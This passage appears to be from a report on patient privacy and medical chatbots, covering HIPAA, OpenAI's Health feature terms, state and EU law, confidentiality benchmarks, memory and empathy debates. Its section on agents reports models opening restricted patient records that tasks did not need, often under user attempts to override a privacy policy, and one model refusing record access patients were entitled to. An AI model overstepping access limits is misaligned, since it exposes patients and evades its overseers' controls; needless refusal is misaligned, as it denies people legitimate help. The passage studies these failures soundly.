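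A patient's message to a hospital's chatbot may go into her medical record and stay there for years, depending on state law and the hospital's policy. She can get a copy and ask for corrections, but HIPAA gives her no right to have it deleted. Her doctors and nurses can read it. The hospital can also use it without asking her, for billing and to check the quality of its care, and it has to report a cancer diagnosis to a state registry. The police can get the message with a warrant or a court order. A lawyer in a civil case can subpoena it, but before handing it over, the hospital normally needs evidence that the lawyer tried to notify her or asked the court to restrict how the record could be used.

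Many people could therefore read her message, but most would have a reason connected with her care or a legal duty. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, information should be shared only in ways that fit the norms of its setting. A nurse who reads about the biopsy does not wrong the patient under this theory, but a hospital would if it passed her message to an advertiser.

Her doctor could break this arrangement, even with good intentions, by pasting the message into an ordinary ChatGPT account to draft a reply. The message would then be on OpenAI's servers with no agreement in place. An expert interviewed in USC Price School's *Why doctors using ChatGPT are unknowingly violating HIPAA* calls this "technically, a data breach", for which the government could fine the hospital.

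### The copy on ChatGPT

HIPAA does not apply when a patient types into ChatGPT herself, because OpenAI is not treating her, insuring her or working for her hospital. Uploading her official record does not change this. Federal law requires hospitals to let patients move their electronic records to services they choose, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the records largely fall outside HIPAA once they reach a consumer service. HIPAA still protects the hospital's own copy.

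The good reply in the first section asked the patient to leave out her name and hospital number. This helps if a stranger ever sees the text, but it does little to hide her identity from the company that runs the chatbot. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (May 2026 version) lists account holders' names, contact details, dates of birth and internet addresses among the data the company collects.

OpenAI keeps the conversation until she deletes it, then removes it within 30 days. It may keep text longer for legal, security or safety reasons, or if it has already separated the text from her account for use in improving its models. Training on conversations is on by default for personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. She can turn it off for new conversations, but if she then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation,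 according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. On the Free and Go plans, OpenAI may also use personal data to choose the ads she sees, subject to her settings.

She may worry more about people she knows. If her employer provides her ChatGPT account, its administrators may be able to read what she wrote about taking time off. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced locked chats, which hide a conversation behind a PIN or the device's lock. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, locking a chat does not change the retention and training settings, so a lock could hide the message from her sister but not from OpenAI.

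OpenAI can also pass her data to its contractors, to a company that buys the business, and to authorities or other third parties to meet a legal demand, prevent harm or protect itself. *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), an article reposted by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warns that lawyers in civil cases face fewer hurdles when they subpoena data held outside HIPAA. If she later sued her employer over sick leave, its lawyers could also bypass OpenAI and ask her to hand over the relevant chats.

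| | Hospital's chatbot | ChatGPT, personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the message | The hospital and its contractors | OpenAI and its contractors |
| For how long | Often years | Until she deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| For what uses | Treatment, billing, running the hospital | Answering her and safety checks; training and personalised ads, depending on her plan and settings |
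| Who can demand it | Courts, police and some public agencies, within HIPAA's limits | Courts, police and others with a valid legal demand |

The consumer service's one advantage is that a patient can usually delete the conversation. Someone who regrets telling a hospital about a drug habit may be unable to get it removed from their record.

### Health in ChatGPT

Until 2026, most people who wanted ChatGPT to read their medical records had to upload files or type in results. On 23 July that year, OpenAI began letting US adults link their records directly through a feature called Health in ChatGPT. Users can connect Apple Health, many hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the testing company Function Health. OpenAI does not intend the feature for clinical use and offers no business associate agreement for it.

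In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised not to use linked records to train its main models or target ads. The promise also covered conversations that used the records, "regardless of the model-training setting" the user had chosen. OpenAI said it would encrypt the data in storage and in transit, with additional protection for linked records. It also said it would delete synced data within 30 days if a user disconnected an account.

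OpenAI has since weakened two of the protections.

| Date in 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|
| January | A limited group gets ChatGPT Health, a separate space whose conversations OpenAI does not use for training |
| 23 July | ChatGPT can use linked records in any conversation, but asks permission by default; OpenAI trains on neither the records nor the conversations that use them |
| 14 September | For new connections, ChatGPT by default no longer asks each time, except before sensitive actions such as emailing health details to someone |
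| 19 November | OpenAI still does not train on the synced records, but may use conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings |

OpenAI's help page still carried the July promise in early November. The new rule is in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, which gives its purpose as "to help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant". Users can opt out in the same place as for other chats. But because training is on by default, people who linked their records in July and never looked at that setting may now be contributing conversations that OpenAI had promised not to use for training. The notice does not specify whether the rule applies to conversations from before November.

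The change matters because a conversation can contain much of the record. If the woman asks what her pathology report means, ChatGPT may quote the report in its answer. That answer could be used for training even though the synced report could not. OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, which lowers the risk without removing it.

OpenAI's promise about ads has narrowed too. In July it covered linked records and the conversations that used them, but the November notice mentions only the synced data. The notice no longer rules out using those conversations to target ads, though this does not show that OpenAI does so.

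Other limits have applied since the launch. Disconnecting an account deletes the synced data but not passages ChatGPT has already quoted in chats, which stay until the user deletes those too. If the memory feature is on, ChatGPT can save details from a health conversation and use them in later ones, though OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains how to keep them in a separate project. Encryption protects the text from thieves and eavesdroppers, but OpenAI's systems have to read it to answer.

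Linked records can also expose information about other people. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that medical records often contain information about relatives who never agreed to share it, and OpenAI invites users to add their family history. A patient's cancer diagnosis may reveal something about their sister's risk before the sister knows about the diagnosis.

Anthropic's chatbot Claude has a similar feature that can connect to Apple Health, Android Health Connect, Function and the records service HealthEx. According to *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Anthropic says that it does not use health data to train models and that users control what they share. This now appears to be a stronger promise than OpenAI's, but that depends largely on whether "health data" includes the conversation as well as the linked record. Anthropic could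 also change its terms, as OpenAI did.

### Which laws bind the company?

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at EPIC, told The Record that ChatGPT "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises" and that its terms could change at any time. The November notice showed that she was right about the terms. Her claim about what binds ChatGPT is a little too strong, because some laws apply to consumer services, though they vary by place.

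The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that breaks a privacy promise may face a penalty. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users when someone obtains their data without permission, including when the company itself shared it. In 2023 the discount drug service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of passing users' health information to Facebook, Google and others. BetterHelp, an online therapy company that had promised to keep people's answers about their mental health private, agreed to pay $7.8 million over similar accusations.

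In a third case from 2023, closer to OpenAI's situation, the FTC accused the genetic testing company Vitagene of rewriting its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had already collected, without properly telling customers or getting their consent. OpenAI could face the same objection if it applied its November rule to older conversations. It has much more freedom with new conversations, because the FTC mostly holds companies to what they have said and does not hold them to a doctor's standard of confidentiality.

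Some states go further, so a patient's rights may depend on where she lives. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects health information held by ordinary companies. A company needs consent to collect or share the information, unless it must do so to provide a service the person requested, and it needs a separate signed authorisation to sell it. People can have their data deleted and can sue over violations. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of what users provide may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada. The Future of Privacy Forum says that if regulators interpret the rules about necessity strictly, such laws could effectively prohibit training on health conversations, even where a company's terms allow it.

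European law protects health information whoever holds it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process health data only on limited grounds, such as the person's explicit consent, and it must assess the risks before doing so on a large scale. People can withdraw their consent and ask the company to erase their data. These rules cover what Europeans type into ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI has not offered the record-linking feature in the EU, the UK or Switzerland.

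Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026), in *Emerging shadow health systems*, argue that the GDPR relies too heavily on consent. They doubt that patients can judge from a privacy policy what a company will do with years of medical data, and they want stricter limits on training, profiling and advertising whether or not the patient agrees. In June 2026, they also called it uncertain whether anyone could trust or enforce OpenAI's promise not to train on health data. OpenAI narrowed that promise five months later.

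Removing names does not fully protect patients' privacy. SAN's *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret* reports that companies can legally sell health data without names, and that AI tools can now work out whose notes they are. Anyone who knew the woman could fairly easily tell that the message was hers, since few people have had a recent biopsy, live with a sister and also have an inflexible job.

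### Deleted chats and shared links

In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as evidence. The order covered most personal accounts and lasted until late September. Anyone who told ChatGPT about an illness that summer and then deleted the chat probably believed it would be gone within a month. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

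Users have also published their own chats by mistake. ChatGPT lets people create a link to a conversation, and in 2025 it offered a checkbox that let search engines find the linked chat. *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through Google, some of them about mental health and other intimate subjects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the option. That summer, *Forbes* reported that more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, had become searchable after users pressed a share button that did not warn them this would happen. Someone who only wanted to send a friend the chatbot's explanation could have made a diagnosis public.

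In these cases, the court order followed normal legal procedure and the sharing features worked as designed, with no hacking involved. Storing less text, or storing it for a shorter time, would have left less to preserve, but better encryption would not have prevented either case.

### What patients expect

*Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* (Becker's Hospital Review) cites a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF in which about a third of US adults said they used chatbots for health advice and 19% said they used them to interpret test results. Few of the people who share their results probably know that HIPAA protects a result in the hospital's portal but not the same result pasted into ChatGPT.

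OpenAI defended its September change by reporting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to stop ChatGPT asking for permission each time. This shows what those users find convenient, but it is weak evidence of what patients in general want, because these users had all decided to link their records and people often dismiss a repeated prompt just to get on with a task. A more revealing figure, which OpenAI reported earlier, is that among people who had the separate Health space in early 2026, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. The company concluded that the separate space was inconvenient. The figure also means that most of these conversations lacked the space's extra protection, because that protection depended on patients opening the right tab.

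Some patients hold back information when they think about privacy. Agaku and colleagues analysed a US national survey in 2014 and found that 12.3% of adults had at some point withheld information from a health professional because of privacy or security concerns. Those who felt they had little say in how their records were used were more likely to have done so. The survey cannot prove that these concerns caused people to withhold information, and it asked about health professionals, not chatbots. But if privacy concerns also lead patients to withhold information from chatbots, poor privacy would make the advice worse too, as missing details did in HELP-Med.

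Patients may also tell chatbots things that they hide from doctors. In *The most honest health conversations* (2026), a physician describes patients who asked about interactions between their glaucoma drops and supplements that they had never mentioned to the doctor who prescribed the drops. The physician worries that the medical record is becoming the "redacted" version of a person's health. These are anecdotes, but they fit the view of some patients, described earlier, that a chatbot does not judge them. If the pattern is common, patients are giving their most sensitive information to the services with the weakest legal duty to protect it.

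By contrast, many of the Boston patients were unsure about AMIE's confidentiality, even though their own clinic was running the study. People can evidently be more guarded with a chatbot that has strong privacy protection than with one that has little. In both cases, it would help to tell them clearly, before their first message, who will keep the text and who can read it.

### Does sharing more lead to better answers?

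The argument for linking medical records to a chatbot is that it can then fit its advice to the patient. *Solidarity or Segregation?* describes how a patient's information is often scattered, with laboratory results in one portal and visit notes in another. It also cites OpenAI's finding that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, when nobody at the practice can review it all together. A chatbot with the full record could compare a new result with old ones, identify a drug interaction, or take into account an allergy that the patient forgot to mention.

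The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health gives some support to this idea. With vital signs and test results, the chatbot was far less likely to alarm people who could safely have stayed at home. But more information can also do harm. In one scenario about suicide, adding normal laboratory results made the crisis banner disappear.

OpenAI offers little evidence on the value of linking records. The company reports that its newer models score better on difficult health tasks, but higher scores do not show that patients get better advice by linking their records than by typing in the relevant facts. It also quotes an early user who turned years of scattered notes into a clear timeline, which is a believable benefit but only one person's account.

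Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, said in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that no studies yet existed of what happens when patients upload their whole records. Cohen also noted that doctors select what they pass on to one another, whereas a patient who links an account may share everything. Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen (2026), in *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot*, include discrimination and wider health disparities among the possible harms. For example, an old psychiatric diagnosis could affect the chatbot's answer about chest pain, much as it can affect a doctor's.

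Patients can often get most of the benefit of a chatbot without sharing their full record. Someone who wants a biopsy result explained needs to share only the diagnosis line and perhaps the paragraph below it, not ten years of prescriptions, a record of a miscarriage or therapy notes. Someone with five illnesses and twelve medicines has a much better reason to link the full record. A trial could compare answers based on a few relevant lines with answers based on the full record, to show which patients benefit enough to justify sharing everything.

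## Can the model itself keep a confidence?

A hospital can sign every contract that privacy law requires and still run a chatbot that tells the wrong person about a patient's illness. Contracts and privacy settings limit what companies do with stored text, but they don't determine what the model writes, which records it opens, or what it brings up from an earlier conversation.

Contextual integrity is a way to judge all three. Helen Nissenbaum formulated the theory in 2004, and Barth and colleagues turned it into a five-part scheme in 2006, according to *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026). The table applies the five parts to the woman with the biopsy result, assuming she has discussed it with her clinic's chatbot.

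| Part | Good care | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The clinic's chatbot | The clinic's chatbot |
| Recipient | Her oncologist | Her sister |
| Type of information | Biopsy result | Biopsy result |
| Condition of transfer | In confidence, for treatment | Without her agreement |

The two transfers differ only in who receives the information and the terms on which it is shared, so a rule such as "never mention a diagnosis" would block the good transfer along with the bad one. The right answer can also change within a day. If the woman asks the chatbot to help her write to her sister, she has given the agreement that was missing. The oncologist needs the pathology report but probably not her remark that she can't face telling her family.

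Under *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, the model should share information only if the situation calls for it and the recipient has a legitimate role in that situation. An oncologist planning treatment meets both conditions, but the same oncologist organising a school fair does not, because a fair doesn't call for anyone's diagnosis. If the sister rings to rearrange the appointment, the situation calls for some information, but she has no right to it unless the woman has agreed. The study also scores whether the model shares information when it should, so a chatbot that kept the result from the oncologist planning treatment would fail. That suits medicine, where a missing fact can delay treatment.

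### Requests that would breach confidentiality

In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) wrote 81 requests that would breach a patient's confidentiality if a model carried them out. The requests cover eight common lapses in health care, including sending more of a record than the recipient needs, emailing the wrong person and posting about a patient on social media. The researchers gave the requests to 15 models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200.

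On average, the models breached confidentiality in 86% of cases. When the researchers added a system prompt warning the models to follow all privacy rules, including HIPAA and its European counterpart, the average fell to 67%, but five models stayed above 90%. The requests also told the models to produce only text for copying, without comment, which might have stopped them from objecting. Removing that instruction lowered the breach rate only from 86% to 84%.

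Many of these requests resemble a busy staff member asking for help with a message. Here the model fails to stop someone else's mistake, which is less serious than revealing a secret unprompted. The failure still matters to a clinic that uses models to draft letters and replies, because the person who made the mistake is unlikely to spot it in the draft.

None of the 15 models came out after June 2025, so the 86% is a poor guide to current ones. Newer models have had mixed results in related tests. Xiong and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on secrets about mental health. In each case, one person had confided in another, and the model had to balance keeping the secret from a third person against a reason to reveal it. General-purpose models typically leaked the secret in more than half of their replies. In a separate task, GPT-5.1's ratings of whether a transfer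 was appropriate closely followed people's ratings (correlation 0.83).

A model may therefore share information it shouldn't, even if it judges the same transfer correctly when asked about it. *MEDPRIV-BENCH* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PrivacyLens, an earlier test outside medicine, models answered questions about privacy correctly but leaked sensitive information when they carried out users' instructions. A clinic that quizzes a chatbot on privacy rules before buying it will learn little about how it handles patients' information in use.

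### Does the patient's language matter?

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models in 15 languages. The models read invented clinical notes containing personal details such as phone numbers, then answered questions that invited those details without directly requesting them. The researchers counted any reply that revealed personal information as a leak. They grouped the languages by how much training text exists in each. The table gives the leak rates for five of the models.

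| Model | Eight high-resource languages, including English | Russian, Vietnamese, Bengali | Swahili, Hausa, Nepali, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 46% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 36% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 58% | 49% | 78% |
| QwQ-32B | 85% | 87% | 88% |

Ghosh and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusions that privacy gets worse in languages with less training text and that GPT-4o-mini leaks least. Two of these models leaked less in the African and Nepali group than in the high-resource group, and Llama 3.2 leaked less than GPT-4o-mini in every group. A low leak rate may also reflect a poor grasp of the language rather than good judgement, since a model that handles Hausa badly may give a useless answer that happens to contain no phone number. The safest conclusion is that a clinic has to test a chatbot for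 both leaks and usefulness in each language its patients use.

### Privacy against usefulness

MedPriv-Bench, a test by Guan and colleagues, scores both privacy and usefulness. They took published case reports and planted invented secrets in them, such as drug use, depression, homelessness or a job that would identify the patient. For each of 2,938 cases, they had a model write a medical question that would be easier to answer well with the secret. They tested nine models on 738 of the cases. A program checked whether each reply revealed a planted secret, and an LLM scored the reply's usefulness from 0 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that revealed at least one secret, with and without an instruction to protect privacy.

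| Model | Leaks, no instruction | Leaks, with instruction | Usefulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 54.6% | 4.89, 4.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 61.4% | 4.71, 4.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 4.72, 4.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 93.2% | 4.14, 4.32 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85.5% | 85.6% | 4.54, 4.48 |

The instruction reduced usefulness only a little, but it reduced leaks substantially in some cases and not at all in others. It worked best on clues to identity. Claude Haiku revealed 36% of these clues without the instruction and 6% with it, while the share of mental health facts it revealed fell only from 88% to 61%. Models with extra medical training did no better than general ones.

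Stronger measures can make a model less useful. Adding random noise to the word choices of Med42, a small medical model, cut its leak rate from 85.5% to 31.3% but lowered its usefulness from 3.87 to 3.03. Fine-tuning it on the benchmark's approved answers reduced leaks to 50.5% and raised usefulness to 4.25, though some of that gain may come from learning the style that scores well on the test. Limiting replies to 100 words cut GPT-5-nano's leaks from 54.6% to 14.8% with a smaller loss of usefulness, from 4.88 to 4.53. Such a limit might also make replies seem less caring, since readers have tended to rate longer answers as more empathetic.

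The leak rates are uncertain. In a sample of 350 replies, the program found leaks in 64% and human raters in 47%. The program overcounted for most models but undercounted for GPT-5-nano, whose long replies it had trouble analyzing. Human raters found similar rates for GPT-5-nano (41%), Qwen (41%) and Claude Haiku (39%), so the differences between models in the table may largely reflect the program's errors.

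A deeper problem is that the score counts a secret as revealed no matter who reads the reply, although the recipient is one of the five parts that determine whether a transfer is proper. Guan and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives in a car and has nowhere to refrigerate injections. One reply mentions both facts and calls for urgent help before discharge, while the approved reply recommends "proper medication storage". If the reader is the patient or the discharge nurse, the first reply is much better because it identifies the obstacle.

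The usefulness score can't correct for this because the grader compares each reply with an approved answer that is itself vague, so the score doesn't capture much of what patients lose when a model is too discreet. MedPriv-Bench's rates are a fair warning about text that other people may read, such as a leaflet left on a kitchen table, but they don't show how often models break a patient's confidence. For the woman with the biopsy, the same caution might remove the one detail that makes her note to the clinic useful, which is that she can only take a call before or after her shift.

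### Records opened but never mentioned

Chatbots increasingly work as agents that can use other software, such as a tool for looking up test results. An agent can invade a patient's privacy before it writes anything. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested this in 374,000 trials with five models and 100 invented patients. The agents had one tool for clinical information, one for laboratory results, and a restricted one that returned names, addresses, passport numbers and other identifying details. Four of the nine tasks, such as checking a date of birth or insurance membership, required the restricted tool, but the other five, such as judging the stage of kidney disease, didn't.

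Every identifying detail was a unique invented value, so the researchers could search the final answers for it. They called it silent access when an agent opened the restricted record but none of these values appeared in its answer. The table covers the tasks that needed no identifying details, and averages over three versions of the instructions: no privacy policy, a short one and a strict one.

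| Model | Opened the restricted record | Opened it and never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

These averages are higher than a clinic should expect in ordinary use, because most of the requests pressured the agent to open more than it needed. When the request was plain and either policy was in place, the first three models had no silent access. Under the strict policy, silent access happened only when the user tried to override the policy, but in those cases between 48% and 93% of the needless openings left no trace in the answer. Opening the record also did not clearly improve the answers.

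Checking the output misses silent access because a good answer about kidney disease contains no passport number, whether or not the agent has read one. Similarly, a receptionist can look up a neighbour's record and tell nobody. Hospitals can catch the receptionist because their systems log who opens each record. An agent needs the same kind of log, with the task and purpose of each access. The harm is similar in both cases because the patient's details have ended up somewhere they did not need to be. With an agent, they may also remain in the logs of the company that runs the model.

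Access limits can prevent the problem, while a log reveals it only afterwards, and only if someone reads it. The most reliable limit is to withhold the restricted tool from an agent whose task doesn't need it. When the task is harder to classify, a second check can approve or refuse each access before it happens. Lee and colleagues tested this on 5,188 accesses that DeepSeek had proposed. When DeepSeek checked its own proposals, it let through 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. Claude Opus let through none of the unnecessary ones and blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. The researchers gave both models the exact rule they had used to label the tasks, so the models would probably do worse in a real clinic.

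Relying on the agent's own judgement is riskier, even with a better model. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites research on workplace agents in which larger models and deeper reasoning did not solve the problem. It adds that training can reduce improper disclosure but still leaves the decision to the model. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 did far better than the others in Lee's test, which suggests the choice of model matters a lot. However, each model ran only once, with one wording of each request.

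Caution also had a downside here. Under the short policy, Claude Opus failed to open the record in 15.4% of the cases that required it. A patient who called to confirm her insurance would then not get the answer she was entitled to. Lee's standard is also stricter than US law, which exempts treatment from its rule on using the minimum necessary information. And real records are harder to divide, because doctors' notes often mix names and symptoms in the same sentence.

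### What the chatbot remembers

*PersistBench* (2026) notes that Claude and Gemini, like ChatGPT, can carry details from one conversation into later ones. In contextual integrity terms, memory changes the condition of transfer. The woman shared her result to get help that night, but the chatbot may now use it in any conversation. Suppose she and her sister plan a birthday dinner on the same tablet a week later, and the chatbot suggests dishes that are gentle during cancer treatment. Her sister learns about the cancer from that suggestion, even though no company has misused the woman's data and no stranger has seen it.

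*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the US about what they tell these systems. Seven welcomed memory because it spared them from repeatedly explaining their disability. A blind participant said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see."

But the details also turned up where they didn't belong. One participant with muscular dystrophy had mentioned that caregivers help in the morning. After that, every reminder to drink water came with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. When the same person asked where to have dinner with a friend, the chatbot said the suggestion didn't fit their diet, which they had discussed with a separate nutrition persona. Another participant did research for clients, and the chatbot began to treat a client's details as the participant's own. A medical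 chatbot that made this mistake could add someone else's illness to a patient's history.

Participants also differed over who was receiving their information. Six thought mainly of the chatbot, which they saw as a helper that wouldn't judge them, and confided in it more freely than in people. Three thought mainly of the company behind it and told the chatbot less. Every message reaches both, but people forget the company more easily when the chatbot seems friendlier.

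Most people don't ask a chatbot to remember their health information. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of 7,051 saved memories, 95% were saved without the user asking ChatGPT to remember anything, and a program classed 41% as health information. An earlier study that Taheri and colleagues cite found health information in the memories of 35% of 80 ChatGPT users.

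The 41% probably overstates the danger. Most of those memories recorded background such as age or occupation, and the same program gave 82% of all memories its lowest risk score. Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. Their examples, including a cough and an evening fever saved as if permanent, are convincing. But their totals don't show that memory concentrates the most sensitive material, because the high-risk share was about 3.6% for both conversations and memories. The histories end in February 2026, before OpenAI introduced a system that builds memory from many conversations in the background, so the current pattern may differ.

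Switching memory off would prevent the scene at the birthday dinner, but it would also bring back the repetition that disabled people found tiring. Keeping it on doesn't guarantee good advice. When the participant with muscular dystrophy felt unwell, a chatbot that had already been told about the condition suggested getting up for a walk.

Taheri's participants mostly wanted something between the two extremes. Two judged a reminder by whether it was relevant, and one of them also wanted the chatbot to explain which earlier remark it was using and why. Some didn't want the chatbot to remember particular subjects, such as gynaecological health. Eight discussed a memory switch on every message, and four of them rejected it because nobody can predict which remark will matter later. A sensible default for a medical chatbot would be to keep health memories within health conversations and ask before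 using them anywhere else.

### Patient records in the training data

A model can also reveal information about someone who has never used it, if its training data included that person's medical notes. Developers use such notes to teach models how doctors describe and treat illness. For *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients, with names left in. They then tested what someone could learn about a patient from the model, depending on how much they already knew about the patient.

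The model revealed almost nothing when given public facts such as a patient's age, occupation and marital status. But a relative or billing clerk could easily have the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and clinic). When the model was given these, 95.9% of its outputs contained word-for-word passages from the patient's notes, drawn from nearly three different notes on average.

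The researchers also tested whether the model's outputs disclosed six sensitive diagnoses, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis scores higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. When given the appointment details, the model reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. It did much worse for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so these scores came mostly from memorised notes rather than from clues such as age or sex.

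These figures count only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which for abortion and HIV was about a third on average. By design, about half of the test patients had each diagnosis. In an ordinary practice, where few patients have HIV, more of the model's claims about it would be false, though a false claim could also hurt a patient. Of the copied text, 36% was standard wording, such as "negative for chest pain", that reveals little about anyone.

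The test was also close to a worst case. The notes still contained names, and the model lacked the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. That training might suppress copying, or it might make the model more responsive to requests for private facts. Removing names before training would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Ronaghi and colleagues cite evidence that software for removing identifying details works less well for some demographic groups, so those patients would face more of the remaining risk.

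A clinic can avoid the risk of memorisation by letting the model look up a record when a patient asks a question, instead of training it on patient notes. The clinic then has to control which records the model opens, as Lee's agents showed.

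## Can a system without feelings give compassionate care?

A chatbot can recognise suffering in a patient's message and suggest something that might relieve it. But compassion also involves being moved to act, and nobody has shown that an LLM can be moved in this way. Some researchers conclude that a chatbot can only imitate compassionate care. Others care more about how the patient feels afterwards than about whether a person or a machine wrote the words, and some want chatbots to be considerate without claiming feelings. The answer affects what a chatbot should write to a frightened patient and whether a clinic has to tell her that a chatbot wrote it.

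### The view that care needs someone who can feel

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". Their subject is clinical empathy, in which a doctor or nurse follows a patient's changing emotions and imagines, with the help of their own emotional response, what the moment is like for that patient. The argument that AI cannot do this runs roughly as follows:

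1. Clinical empathy is a kind of attention that depends on having emotions and wanting to help.
2. An AI system has no emotions and no wish to help. It can only infer what a patient probably feels.
3. Such an inference is not empathy, however accurate it is.
4. Therefore an AI system cannot give clinical empathy.

Montemayor and colleagues accept that AI may become good at recognising emotions, but they compare such a system to a psychopath, who can read people well but feels no remorse. They also claim that a system with no intention to help can "care" for someone only by accident. That seems too strong. A smoke alarm has no intentions either, but it doesn't go off in a fire by accident, because its makers designed and tested it to detect smoke.

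A more serious difficulty is that the benefits of clinical empathy may not depend on what the doctor feels. Montemayor and colleagues point to three: patients reveal more of their history, follow treatment more often and cope better with bad news. For example, a patient may mention anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and explain further only if the doctor responds to the anxiety. These benefits depend on the patient feeling that someone is attending to her, and the researchers leave open whether the doctor must have any particular feeling for this to happen. A good enough imitation might therefore bring some of the same benefits, but only experiments can show whether it does.

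Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, makes a different argument, based on effort. Empathy takes effort, and people do not make that effort for everyone, so someone who receives it learns that she matters. A chatbot makes no such effort, so its reply does not show this. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that human empathy also changes what people expect of a relationship, including how committed the other person will be in future. If the woman with the biopsy result gets a call from her oncologist in the evening, she learns something about how the oncologist will treat her next month, but she learns nothing similar from a kind message from ChatGPT.

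This explains well why people might value human empathy more, but it doesn't show that empathy is worthless without the signal. An emergency doctor can comfort a patient even when neither expects to see the other again.

### The view that the effect on the patient matters most

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, decline to debate whether AI can really be empathic. The four of them had disagreed in the past about the value of empathy itself, but they agree on this argument:

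1. People are better off when they feel heard, understood and cared for.
2. AI's expressions of empathy can make people feel this way, even when they know the source.
3. AI can supply such expressions without tiring and without favouring anyone.
4. Therefore empathic AI could improve human welfare.

An example from the COVID-19 pandemic gives some support to the idea that something without feelings can give compassionate care. Intensive care staff filled latex gloves with warm water and placed them in the hands of isolated patients. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, reports that patients' oxygen levels rose and their blood pressure fell after they received this "love glove". However, the study did not compare the glove with a human hand. In other experiments that Wagner cites, people found human touch more comforting than a robot's, even when the physical sensation was identical.

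The claim that chatbots don't show favouritism is the easiest to challenge. Inzlicht and colleagues based it on their own trials, in which ChatGPT expressed equal empathy for different groups when given prompts inspired by classic psychology experiments. But larger tests, described earlier, have found that several models change their medical advice according to a patient's race, income or way of writing. The argument doesn't depend on this premise, though, since a somewhat biased chatbot could still comfort many people who would otherwise have nobody.

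It is harder to settle whether feeling cared for leaves people better off over time. Inzlicht and colleagues worry that people who get used to a chatbot's endless patience may find their friends disappointing or stop practising empathy themselves. A chatbot that sympathises with everything could also encourage bad behaviour. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people will both seek and give less empathy, because a chatbot is always available and asking another person is often an imposition. These are only predictions so far, but they do show that a patient's rating immediately after a reply can't establish that the reply was good for her.

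*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) argues that chatbots can be judged by their behaviour, since health care usually judges clinicians that way too. The usual clinical definition of empathy doesn't require sharing the patient's feelings, so a chatbot could plausibly meet it. The argument is fair for empathy, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot can give compassionate care, because patients distinguished compassion from empathy by its motive and by the help that came with it.

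### The view that chatbots should be considerate without claiming feelings

After scoring the HELP-Med conversations, Amelung and colleagues preferred useful context to condolences. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

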